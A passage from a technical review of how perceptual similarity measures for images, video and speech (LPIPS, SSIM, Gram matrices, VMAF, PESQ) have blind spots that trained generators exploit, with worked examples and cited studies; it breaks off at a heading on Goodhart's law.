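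The autoencoder trained with the colour-invariant network got colours wrong, even though the pixel term in the loss penalises colour errors. The one trained with AlexNet corrupted fine details. The colour result is more convincing because the flaw matches an invariance that was known beforehand.

The explanation for AlexNet is weaker. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that its stride of 4 "perhaps" causes the flaws, but the two comparators also differ in size and training task, and nobody trained an AlexNet with a smaller stride to check. They also judged the flaws by eye.

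In another experiment in the same work, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a generator to rebuild photos from AlexNet's last layers. It recovered colours, textures and the positions of objects, even from the predicted class probabilities. Deep layers therefore keep traces of many details that aren't needed to classify the image, which limits how blind the features can be. But the generator had learned to amplify those traces, and a plain feature distance may give them very little weight.

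### Classifier accuracy and human judgment

If learning to recognise objects makes features insensitive to noise, blur and small shifts, better classifiers should make worse similarity measures. Kumar and colleagues found that this happens once classifiers pass a modest accuracy, but apparently for a different reason.

Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, and scored each network's features on the 2AFC test, where people reach 73.9% and AlexNet's features reach 68.9%. As classification accuracy increased, agreement with people first rose and then fell. A ResNet (a common family of recognition networks) with only 6 layers scored 69.1%, one with 18 layers 68.5% and one with 200 layers 67.6%. Stopping the training of the 200-layer network after a few passes through the data raised its score to 69.5% but made it much less accurate at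 classification. These differences are small, but the pattern held for most of the settings they varied.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether lost sensitivity caused the low agreement. For examples on which all participants agreed, they measured how much farther from the original each network placed the worse copy than the better one. This gap was not consistently smaller in networks with low agreement, and in the 200-layer network it stayed fairly constant during training while agreement fell. They also ruled out several other explanations and left the cause open. However, the gap is an average over a fixed set of distortions, so it could stay the same while the network lost sensitivity in some directions and gained it in others.

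### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for invariances without choosing the distortions in advance. They recorded a network's responses to a photo at one layer, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same responses at that layer. They accepted the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of photos and the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted these *model metamers* into 16 categories.

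Metamers from early layers generally looked much like the original photo. People recognised fewer and fewer of those from later layers, and at the last layers their accuracy was close to chance, about 6%. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise, although the network classified them correctly and with confidence.

 All ten standard vision networks in the study showed this pattern, and so did networks trained without labels.

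The need to name objects can't fully explain these invariances. If it did, different networks would share them. But other networks mostly failed to recognise the late metamers too, so many of the invariances are peculiar to a single network. Saini and colleagues found something similar when they altered eight images in ways chosen to have little effect on JLD's main term. The alterations changed that term about as much as random noise of equal pixel size did (1.23 times as much), but they changed LPIPS 14.5 times as much as the noise did.

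Adversarial training and blur filters both made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training uses images with tiny alterations chosen to make the network misclassify them. Random alterations of the same size didn't help. Adding blur filters to AlexNet to reduce aliasing helped mainly at the intermediate layers. This supports the idea that skipping positions without blurring first causes some of the blindness. Neither change made metamers from the last layers as recognisable as natural photos.

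These results apply most directly to losses that use only deep layers. LPIPS also compares early layers, and an image that matches at every layer is much harder to find. But the test is lenient because people only had to name the object, so an early-layer metamer could pass even with a visible grid pattern all over it.

Later work adds two qualifications. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* matched the late layers of several networks at once and obtained natural-looking, recognisable images, which is expected if the networks' invariances differ. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for invariant images without using gradients. For standard networks, its late-layer images were much easier for other networks to recognise than gradient-based metamers, although they were farther from the original photo. The appearance of a network's invariances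 therefore depends partly on the search method. A generator also learns from gradients, but it adjusts its parameters rather than the pixels directly, so neither search method exactly reproduces how it is trained.

### Low-level sensitivity in newer networks

VGG and AlexNet are old, and newer networks learn from far more images. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics…*, tested 45 newer image encoders with patterns from human vision experiments. Like Hammou and colleagues, they added faint stripes to a plain grey image, and they measured the distance between the two images as the angle between their features.

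None of the encoders followed the human detection threshold across stripe widths, and some gave a distance of zero for most patterns near that threshold. The encoders matched people much better when another pattern partly masked the stripes, and some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (a network trained on images with captions) then did as well as ColorVideoVDP or better. Cai and colleagues suggest that networks have little chance to learn about faint patterns on blank backgrounds because natural photos contain few of them, but plenty of overlapping patterns. Neither an encoder's size nor its performance on other tasks predicted how well it matched people.

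Contrast is another weak point. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) changed the contrast of 50 photos and compared the results with the originals using four encoders from AI models that accept images. Level-10 distortions scored as slightly more similar to the originals than level-5 ones. JLD also correlates poorly with human ratings for global contrast changes (0.378).

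*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images that uses the features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Moderate blur, noise and JPEG compression barely affected the detector. Passing real photos through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator, leaves high-frequency traces in them, but the detector still correctly accepted 95.5% of them as real, down from 97.9%. This insensitivity is useful in a detector of fully generated images, but in a training loss it would let a decoder leave such traces in its images. However, the features may contain some information about the traces that the detector doesn't use.

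### What agreement with people can establish

Zhang and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about recognition features. They found that networks trained on quite different tasks, with and without labels, predicted human judgments better than the older formulas did, while an untrained network did much worse. They suggest that perceptual similarity results from learning to predict important structure in the world. If so, people should also discard much of what networks learn to discard in training.

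This evidence rules out the simplest version of the blindness argument, that recognition networks are completely blind to noise and blur. Both are among the 20 basic distortions in the 2AFC data, and a network that could not detect them could not have done so well. The usual reply, as with JLD earlier, is that a fixed list of distortions, here 425 types, covers few of the directions in which an optimiser can change an image.

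Counting alone doesn't settle the matter, because random noise has a component in every direction. But random noise tests only the average sensitivity. With the Hessian $H$ of the distance, as defined earlier, small noise of variance $\sigma^2$ has the expected distance

$$\mathbb{E}\, d(x_0, x_0 + n) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

which depends only on the sum of the eigenvalues. Imagine a measure with all its sensitivity in 1 of every 423 directions, the simplified picture of LPIPS from before. It would give random noise the same average score as a measure that spread the same total evenly, and it would rank weak and strong noise correctly. A generator could put its errors entirely into the other 422 directions, where the approximate score is zero.

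So the reply is sound, at least for noise. JLD, for example, has the best average agreement with ratings in its comparison, yet Saini and colleagues warn that optimising it directly can exploit the feature directions it discards. The reply shows that a measure can agree with ratings and still have large blind spots, but not that ordinary training finds them.

### Which invariances help

Feature distances produce sharper images than pixel distance because they have some invariance. Suppose a thin bright line is equally likely to belong in either of two neighbouring pixels, so the target is (9, 0) or (0, 9), and the generator can't tell which. The table compares three outputs under squared pixel error and under squared error after max pooling, which turns both targets into 9.

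| Output | Average pixel error | Average error after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0), a sharp line in one position | 81 | 0 |
| (4.5, 4.5), a blurred line | 40.5 | 20.25 |
| (9, 9), a line twice as thick | 81 | 0 |

Pixel error favours the blurred line, while pooling favours a sharp line in either position. This invariance to position is helpful, because people would hardly notice which position the generator used. But pooling also gives the thick line a perfect score, which is harmful because people might well notice the extra thickness.

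People do tolerate very small shifts. Ghildyal and Liu showed 30 participants pairs of 256×256-pixel crops and asked whether the two were the same. Participants knew that there might be a shift, but they still said yes for 80.7% of the pairs with a one-pixel shift and 56.0% of those with a two-pixel shift, compared with 93.3% of the identical pairs. At nine pixels, they said yes for only 10.0%. People tolerate larger differences in texture, and few would notice if one patch of grass replaced another. This is partly why DISTS, a later measure, compares feature statistics.

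LPIPS is less tolerant of small shifts than people are. Ghildyal and Liu shifted the altered copies in the 2AFC data by one pixel and counted how often this changed which copy a measure scored as closer to the original. On small patches, the result changed in 6.8% of cases for the AlexNet version of LPIPS and 12.3% for pixel distance. A version of LPIPS that they redesigned and retrained to tolerate shifts lowered the rate to 3.5% without reducing agreement with people's judgments.

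*Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues, 2022) tested larger shifts with handmade images. In five of the pairs, a detailed region moved across a plain background. In all five, comparing features position by position, as LPIPS does, rated plain or random images as closer to the original than the shifted version was. Comparing each channel's average over the whole image passed all five tests. But with VGG features, averaging passed only one of five tests in which the background changed colour, and the position-by-position comparison passed four.

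Sjögren and colleagues also swapped black and white in simple patterns. Nearly all the swapped patterns were close to the originals in feature distance, because many channels respond to edges and shapes regardless of which side is dark. The researchers count this as a strength, and it is one for finding similar patterns. But swapping black and white would be an obvious error for a network that restores damaged photos, and a loss should penalise it heavily.

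## Blind spots that come from the formula, not the network

Recognition training can't be the only source of blind spots, because measures that involve no recognition network have them too. SSIM and the usual scores for video and speech quality are largely hand-written formulas. Each discards some information, and systems tuned to score well on them tend to produce the kinds of flaws that the formulas ignore. The Gram matrix, a summary of texture, has the same problem, although it is usually computed from a recognition network's features.

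### Brightness and noise in SSIM

SSIM compares two images through a small window centred on each pixel. If $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the average brightness in the two windows, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the variances and $v_{xy}$ the covariance, the score at that pixel is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\,m_x m_y + C_1}{m_x^2 + m_y^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\,v_{xy} + C_2}{v_x + v_y + C_2}$$

The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. The constants keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over its pixels.

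Suppose a generator makes a patch uniformly too bright, so that its average is 138 instead of 128. Adding a constant changes neither the variances nor the covariance, so the second factor stays at exactly 1. The first is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 128 \cdot 138 + 6.5}{128^2 + 138^2 + 6.5} = \frac{35{,}334.5}{35{,}434.5} \approx 0.997$$

The mean squared error of this patch is 100. Other changes with the same squared error get very different scores:

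| Change with a mean squared error of 100 | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Uniform shift from 128 to 138 | 0.997 |
| Uniform shift from 10 to 20 | 0.80 |
| Random noise on a flat patch | 0.37 |
| The same noise on a patch with a strong edge (variance 2,500) | 0.98 |

Some of this is deliberate and sensible, since a fixed step in brightness is harder to see on a bright background, and strong edges and busy textures partly hide noise. But the differences are large and carry over to the gradient. For the first and third rows, weakening the noise slightly lowers the loss about 86 times as fast as reducing the brightness shift by the same amount.

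### Networks trained on SSIM

In *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to clean up noisy camera data, raise the resolution of photos or repair damage from heavy JPEG compression. The training losses were SSIM, its multi-scale version MS-SSIM and plain pixel errors.

The networks trained on MS-SSIM tended to make colours duller. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to SSIM's weak response to uniform shifts. They computed the score separately for red, green and blue, so a uniform shift in one channel changes the colour. Such a shift lowers the score least where that channel is strong, as blue is in a sky.

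Single-scale SSIM also caused artifacts that varied with window size. With a large window, the network left a halo of noise around edges, because every window that overlaps an edge has a high variance, and noise in such a window lowers the SSIM score only slightly, as in the last row of the table. A small window reduced the halo but left blotches in flat areas.

The results for JPEG repair are the most striking, though they need some care:

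| Training loss | MS-SSIM (higher is better) | Squared pixel error × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unrepaired JPEG) | 0.9672 | 0.65 |
| Squared pixel error | 0.9692 | 0.65 |
| Absolute pixel error | 0.9714 | 0.60 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.9674 | 1.93 |
| MS-SSIM and absolute error | 0.9734 | 0.56 |

The network trained on MS-SSIM tripled the squared error of the images it was supposed to repair, but their MS-SSIM score hardly changed, so the score is blind to whatever went wrong. However, this network also did worse on MS-SSIM than the one trained on absolute error, so it had not learned to produce images that score very well but look bad. Zhao and colleagues say convergence does not explain the weak results of SSIM losses, but they trained on a faster approximation of MS-SSIM, and the approximation may account for part of the failure.

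Their remedy was to add a term that sees what MS-SSIM misses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = 0.84\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MS-SSIM}} + 0.16\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}}$ is the absolute pixel error, weighted towards the centre of each window. It penalises an error of 10 levels equally wherever the error occurs, so it preserves colours and brightness, while MS-SSIM preserves contrast. The weight of 0.84 makes the two terms contribute about equally. In all three tasks, the mixed loss scored best on all nine measures that Zhao and colleagues computed, including several that were not part of the loss. They didn't run a formal test with viewers. SSIM is still a common choice, and *FSC-loss* (2025) calls it "a widely used loss for image restoration".

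A more extreme case is GMSD, a hand-written measure that compares the strength of edges at each pixel and takes the standard deviation of the results across the image. If a distortion is large but equally bad everywhere, the standard deviation is zero, which GMSD counts as a perfect match. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, point out this flaw. They also used each of 17 measures, some hand-written and some built on networks, to try to recover a photo by starting from noise or a JPEG copy and adjusting the pixels to improve the score. Many of the measures that discard information produced images that looked worse than the JPEG copy, often with artifacts specific to the measure.

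MS-SSIM did recover the photo in this test, even though small networks trained with it produce dull colours. This is probably because its response to brightness is weak but not zero. An optimiser that can set every pixel freely can remove the heavily penalised errors first and then the lightly penalised ones. A small network can't remove every error, so training reduces the heavily penalised ones and leaves the others.

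### Two textures with the same Gram matrix

For texture, where exact positions matter little, a popular choice is to compare *Gram matrices*. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $k$ in some layer of a network, usually VGG, the Gram matrix has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Each entry records how strongly two channels respond in the same places, added up over the whole image. The sum discards the places themselves, which is the purpose of the method. It also discards something that matters. For a single channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, dividing by the number of positions $n$ gives

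$$\frac{1}{n} G = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

This is the *uncentred second moment*, the average of the squared responses. It doesn't record how much of the total comes from the mean and how much from the variation.

| Responses of the channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.707 everywhere | 0.707 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 at half of the positions, 1 at the other half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

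The example comes from *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (Risser, Wilmot and Barnes, 2017). If the channel were pixel brightness, the first row would be a flat grey image and the second could be a black-and-white one. A Gram loss would score them as identical, so this ambiguity would exist even without a recognition network. The Fréchet distance would distinguish them because it compares the mean and the covariance separately, but it ignores everything beyond those two moments.

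With many channels, the entries of the Gram matrix restrict one another, so it is less obvious that the ambiguity remains. Risser and colleagues looked for linear transformations of the features, plus a constant, that would set every channel's variance to a chosen value without changing the Gram matrix. For $m$ channels, such a transformation has $m(m+1)$ adjustable numbers and must satisfy only $m(m+3)/2$ equations. With 64 channels, that is 4,160 numbers and 2,144 equations. Quadratic equations can lack a solution even when there are spare numbers, so they also tested large sets of random cases numerically, with up to 64 channels, and found a solution every time. They assumed, but did not show, that the network is flexible enough for some image to produce the transformed features.

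The flaws in actual textures fit the explanation. When Risser and colleagues synthesised a large texture with a Gram loss, its brightness and contrast varied visibly between regions. Careful tuning for that image reduced the variation but left faint ghosting. The problem got worse as the output got larger.

Their remedy is a *histogram loss*, which compares the whole distribution of responses instead of one average. In the example, one histogram has all its values at 0.707 and the other has half at 0 and half at 1, so the two no longer match. Used alone, the histogram loss often kept the brightness steadier but could break up small structures, which makes sense because a histogram of one channel doesn't record which other channels respond in the same place. The Gram matrix does record this, and using the two losses together gave the best textures.

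### A video score that rewards contrast

VMAF is Netflix's measure of video quality and a de facto standard for evaluating video compression. It combines several hand-written measures using a regression fitted to human ratings. Unlike SSIM and the Gram matrix, it can score an altered video above a perfect copy.

One of its components, VIF, treats the altered video as the original multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise of variance $\sigma_V^2$. At a single location where the original has variance $S$, the score is

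$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 S}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_N^2}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{S}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_N^2$ stands for noise in the viewer's own visual system. (The full measure sums the top and the bottom over all locations before dividing.) Compression blurs detail, which lowers $g$ below 1, and it adds noise, so the score is below 1. But if somebody multiplies the contrast by 1.5, then $g = 1.5$ and $\sigma_V^2 = 0$. With $S$ ten times $\sigma_N^2$, the score is about 1.32. Another component has a special rule for contrast enhancement with a similar effect.

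In 2019, a group at Moscow State University began to examine how easily people could take advantage of this. Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, adjusted the contrast of four videos before compressing them. On one video, VMAF rose from 68 to 74 while SSIM slipped from 0.88 to 0.86. Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, let a search algorithm tune the adjustments on 618 videos. The most effective method, which increases contrast region by region, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. (Scores like these are possible only without the cap of 100 that the software normally applies.)

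Siniukov and colleagues also asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos. The originals won 58.3% of their comparisons, although the adjustments had raised VMAF by an average of 46%. The researchers conclude that the versions were mostly hard to tell apart, but preferences varied by method. Viewers ranked sharpening combined with a brightness correction last, and they preferred one adjusted version, made by remapping the range of brightness, to the original. An enhanced video therefore sometimes merits a higher score than a perfect copy, but VMAF keeps rising even when the enhancement is excessive.

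Netflix had responded in 2020. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains that the reward for enhancement is part of the design, but that it gets in the way when people want to compare compression methods alone. Li introduced a "no enhancement gain" mode, NEG, which caps $g$ at 1 and limits the other component in a similar way. On one test frame, without the cap of 100, the scores were:

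| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF with NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |

In one comparison, NEG reverses VMAF's ranking. Google had added a mode to its video encoder that processes the picture to raise VMAF. On a compressed version of the same frame, this mode raised VMAF from 95.1 to 104.8 but lowered the NEG score from 93.4 to 87.7. On two databases of compressed video, NEG agreed with human ratings as well as ordinary VMAF did, so testing on those databases could not have revealed the problem.

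Siniukov and colleagues inflated NEG scores too, by 5.93% on average and by up to 23.6%, with sharpening and a brightness correction. Netflix has since replaced the whole measure. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *VMAF v1* that the old version penalised lost detail but could be too lenient on added flaws such as blocky patches, and tended to favour compression settings that produce them. The new version includes a component for added flaws. It also turns NEG on by default, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*, a summary of the announcement.

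All these adjustments came from people or from simple search programs. VMAF isn't differentiable, so a generator can't train on it directly, but Netflix and the University of Texas at Austin have trained a network to approximate its scores.

### The PESQetarian

The best-documented case of a network learning to exploit a formula's blind spots involves speech audio. PESQ, a 2001 formula designed for telephone systems, compares a speech recording with a clean reference and predicts how listeners would rate it. Although its successor, POLQA, has officially replaced it, researchers still routinely use PESQ to rank speech enhancers, networks that remove background noise.

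de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained the same network once on squared error and once on a differentiable approximation of PESQ, and named the second version the PESQetarian. DNSMOS, in the last column, is a quality score that needs no clean reference.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 |
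| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 |

The PESQetarian's PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but its output scores worse than the noisy input on the other two measures. POLQA could process only a little over half of the files. Ten audio experts rated ten samples without knowing which system had produced them. They ranked the network trained on squared error first, the noisy input second and the PESQetarian last, probably because it adds high-pitched artifacts. A speech recogniser could still make out most of the words, getting 8.5% of them wrong, against 8.3% for the noisy input.

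To look for other loopholes, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version to raise PESQ while making the waveform as different as possible from the clean one. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings, which it estimates from the sum of the squared samples. A single huge sample dominates that sum, so PESQ misjudges the loudness and badly underestimates the noise in the rest of the recording. PESQ doesn't penalize the click because its next step multiplies the first sample by zero.

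The trick works without a network. Replacing only the first sample of each noisy file with the value 666 raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024. A more robust estimate of loudness made the differentiable version of PESQ almost immune to this click and barely changed how closely it agreed with the real PESQ. The PESQetarian, however, depends on other loopholes.

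De Oliveira and colleagues also adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, leaving the beginning and end untouched to rule out clicks. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 and every other score got worse, so the problem doesn't depend on one network design. They caution that the loopholes a network finds vary with the loss weights and the random starting point, and that training may not find any.

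Artifacts are easier to predict from a simple formula. The dull colours follow almost directly from the first factor of SSIM, and the uneven textures from $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. PESQ has many more steps, and De Oliveira and colleagues worked out the cause of the click from the source code only after a network had produced it. They did not trace the PESQetarian's high-pitched artifacts to any particular step.

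## How training leads a generator into blind spots

A blind spot does harm only when a generator produces images with flaws that the measure fails to penalize. Training can lead to such images by leaving flaws from the generator's design uncorrected, reducing accuracy in qualities that the measure ignores, or adding flaws that improve the score.

### Flaws that training leaves in place

Many generators begin with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in several steps, often using a layer called a *transposed convolution*. For each point of the small grid, this layer adds a weighted patch to the larger one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) points out that these patches overlap unevenly unless their width is a multiple of the distance between them.

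In one dimension, suppose the patches are three pixels wide, start two pixels apart, and each have weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Every second pixel then lies in two patches and the rest lie in one. If every point of the small grid has the value 1, the output alternates between $w_2$ and $w_1 + w_3$, which gives 1, 2, 1, 2 when all the weights are 1. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels lie in four patches and others in only one, which produces a checkerboard.

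The layer can still produce a flat output if training finds weights with $w_1 + w_3 = w_2$. Squared pixel error does find them. For a flat target of 3, gradient descent from (1, 1, 1) ends at (1.5, 3, 1.5). Now replace pixel error with the measure from the four-pixel example, which averages neighbouring pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left( \frac{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}{2} - 3 \right)^2$$

All three weights have the same derivative, so gradient descent raises them equally and ends at (2, 2, 2). The pixels are then 2, 4, 2, 4. Their average is right and the loss is zero, but the stripes are twice as strong as before training.

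Real checkerboards are also most visible in strong colours. Odena and colleagues' explanation is that a layer can produce the average colour by adding a constant everywhere, while an unusual colour has to come mostly from the patches.

There is good evidence that the pattern comes from the generator's design. It appeared in generators with random weights, before any training, and disappeared when the generator enlarged the grid by copying pixels and then applied an ordinary convolution. Balanced weights could in principle avoid the pattern, but they rule out many useful filters and so reduce the network's capacity. Even when patches overlapped evenly, networks often learned filters that caused a milder version of the pattern.

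The choice of similarity measure also affects the results. Kettunen and colleagues trained networks to remove noise from photos and raise their resolution, and found that LPIPS sometimes led to strange, poor solutions in certain network designs, including ones with transposed convolutions. They never saw this with E-LPIPS, their modified version of LPIPS. Grid patterns can also appear without transposed convolutions. In *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model*, Czolbe, Krause and colleagues (2020) got them when they used LPIPS to train a model whose decoder enlarges images by smooth interpolation.

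### Accuracy taken from what the measure ignores

Suppose a generator has 10 units of capacity. It spends $a$ units on a quality the measure scores, such as texture, and $b$ units on one it doesn't score, such as exact colour. The errors are $v = 10 - a$ and $u = 10 - b$. The true loss is $v^2 + u^2$, but training uses only $v^2$.

| $a$ | $b$ | Measured loss $v^2$ | True loss $v^2 + u^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
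| 5 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 52 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 68 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The even split gives the lowest possible true loss, but training moves away from it. The derivative of the measured loss $v^2$ with respect to $a$ is $-2v$, which reaches zero only when $v$ does, so training keeps moving capacity away from colour until none is left there and the true loss has doubled. Each unit moved lowers the measured loss by less than the one before and raises the true loss by more. The first unit lowers the measured loss by 9 and raises the true loss by 2, while the last lowers the measured loss by 1 and raises the true loss by 18.

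This also happens when the measure is only partly blind. If it gives colour a quarter of its proper weight, the training loss is $v^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}u^2$, which is lowest at $v = 2$ and $u = 8$, where the true loss is 68.

With 20 units of capacity, any positive weight on colour, however small, would eventually bring both errors to zero. This fits the earlier results for MS-SSIM, which recovered a photo when the optimiser could set every pixel freely but dulled colours when used to train small networks. With a weight of exactly zero, however, the spare capacity gets no gradient towards colour.

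In real networks, this trade-off happens because the same weights affect several qualities, not because the network has a budget of interchangeable units. An update that sharpens texture may also shift a colour. The trade-off should be weaker in larger generators, but extra size doesn't correct a flaw that receives no gradient.

### Flaws that improve the score

When the similarity measure is a distance, a perfect copy scores zero, which no flawed image can beat. But a generator can rarely produce a perfect copy, and among the images it can produce, a flawed one may score best.

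Suppose a measure compares only the mean and variance of brightness in a patch. The real patch shows grass and has a variance of 100. The generator doesn't have enough information to place each blade, so it produces a blurred patch with a variance of 25. Adding random noise with a variance of 75, or doubling the contrast of the blurred patch, would bring the variance to 100 and make the score perfect. Once the output contains a trace of noise, strengthening it lowers the loss, so training strengthens it. The same thing happens when a generator learns to add noise because it lowers FID, and it happened with the click that raised PESQ scores.

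The gradient can also add a pattern to the image. Suppose a measure adds up the pixel values in windows that are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, and every target pixel is 10, so each window should total 30. If the image starts out black, every second pixel gets twice the gradient of its neighbours because it lies in two windows. Ignoring the edges, gradient descent on the pixels ends with values that alternate between 12 and 6. Each window then totals 12 + 6 + 12 = 30 and the loss is zero, but the image has stripes that neither the target nor the starting image had.

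Odena and colleagues saw this happen with discriminators. When the discriminator's first layer skipped every second position, the generator's images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels, but with an ordinary first layer the pattern was very mild. A discriminator isn't a fixed measure, but the same arithmetic applies to a recognition network that skips positions, as AlexNet does.

A bad output may disrupt training even if it doesn't get the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies the errors of a proxy score by their effect on policy-gradient training, which samples outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, training can end up producing it. If it scores between the current average and the best output, training can still stall near it for a while. This result is only suggestive for generators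 that train through a measure's derivatives, because they behave differently, but it could be one explanation for the poor solutions that LPIPS sometimes produced.

### Why the same flaw appears in every image

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, and a generator uses the same weights for every image. The gradient for those weights is therefore an average over many positions and images, and this averaging favours some flaws over others.

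Suppose the gradient for adding a certain speckle has size 1, but its sign varies at random from image to image. Averaged over 10,000 images, it shrinks to about 0.01. The gradient for a grid pattern might be only 0.1, but if its sign is always the same, the average stays at 0.1. So training tends to find flaws that lower the loss a little everywhere, and these show up as repeated patterns. Their spacing often reveals which layer caused them. Odena and colleagues found that a transposed convolution in the last layer alone produced a pattern that repeated every two pixels, while transposed convolutions in the last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels.

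A generator can also exploit a measure's fixed layout. Watson's perceptual model, a hand-written measure from image compression, compares images in separate blocks of 8×8 pixels. Czolbe and colleagues warn that a powerful generator can exploit these fixed blocks, leaving visible artifacts along their edges. They shifted the grid at random during training so that no pixel was always at a block's edge.

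An *adversarial example* is an image altered to mislead a network. The search for one works on a single image and can set each pixel freely, as in the A1 attack on LPIPS, so it can use a blind spot that exists only around that image. A generator can't easily do this, so adversarial examples reveal more blind spots than ordinary training will find.

Unlike an adversarial example, a flaw in a generator's weights carries over to new images. Testing on new photos, the standard check for overfitting, won't reveal the flaw if the test uses the same similarity measure as training. The contrast is not absolute, because a generator's output also depends on its input. A large generator could learn to add noise only in hair, for example.

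### Blur from averaging is a different failure

Squared pixel error has no blind spots, yet it favours flat grey in the zebra example. It penalises the grey image, but guessing the position of the stripes produces a larger error on average.

A better measure doesn't remove this problem. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, distinguish two goals for a network that restores damaged images. *Distortion* is the average distance between each output and the correct image. *Perceptual quality*, in their sense, is how closely the outputs as a group follow the distribution of real images, whatever the correct answer was. They define

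$$P(D) = \min\; d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)] \le D$$

where $\Delta$ is the similarity measure, $d$ is the gap between the distribution of real images, $p_X$, and that of the outputs, $p_{\hat X}$, and the minimum runs over all possible restoration methods. They prove that $P(D)$ never increases as the allowed distortion $D$ grows, for any measure $\Delta$. For most common choices of $d$, the curve is also convex, because switching at random between two methods gives their average distortion and at most their average gap. Convexity means that, for a method that is already very accurate, a little more accuracy costs a lot of realism.

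This result alone would allow a flat curve, on which the most accurate outputs are also perfectly realistic. A second result makes that unlikely. When the input leaves several answers open and the most accurate method is unique, that method may happen to be perfectly realistic, but an arbitrarily small change in the mix of images can make it no longer so. If the most accurate method is not unique, as can happen with many-to-one VGG features, at least one of the tied methods has the wrong distribution. Blind spots contribute to the trade-off in this case, because the measure gives no reason to prefer a realistic method over the others tied with it.

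For squared error, the exact curve is known. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses a formula that Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021:

$$D(P) = D^* + \left( \max\{P^* - P,\, 0\} \right)^2$$

$D^*$ is the lowest possible average error, $P$ is the allowed distance between the outputs and real images as groups, and $P^*$ is that distance for the outputs with the lowest error. The zebra stripes follow it exactly, with $D^* = 0.25$ and $P^* = 0.5$ per pixel:

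| Output | Distance from real patterns | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Faint stripes (0.25 and 0.75), position guessed | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Full stripes, position guessed | 0 | 0.5 |

Perfect realism doubles the error here. Blau and Michaeli prove that under squared error it never has to cost more than that.

This failure can produce blank images as well as blurry ones. In another experiment, a model was trained to remove heavy noise from pictures of handwritten digits, using a loss that counts every wrong answer equally, so averaging the possible answers had no benefit. As the noise got stronger, more of the results were blank. Blank pictures made up only about 9% of the data, but they were all identical, so a blank was a far likelier guess than any particular picture of a digit.

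Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 methods for raising the resolution of photos, using six similarity measures, including a VGG feature distance. They scored realism with NIQE, an automatic measure that is itself a proxy. Under each of the six measures, no method did well on both similarity and realism, and among the best methods, those that scored better on one scored worse on the other. The trade-off tended to be milder for measures that capture what a picture shows.

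If the input determines the picture completely, as with an autoencoder whose code is long enough, the generator has nothing left to average. The blur that averaging causes can then disappear, but a flaw that the measure ignores can remain.

### Goodhart's law and omitted qualities

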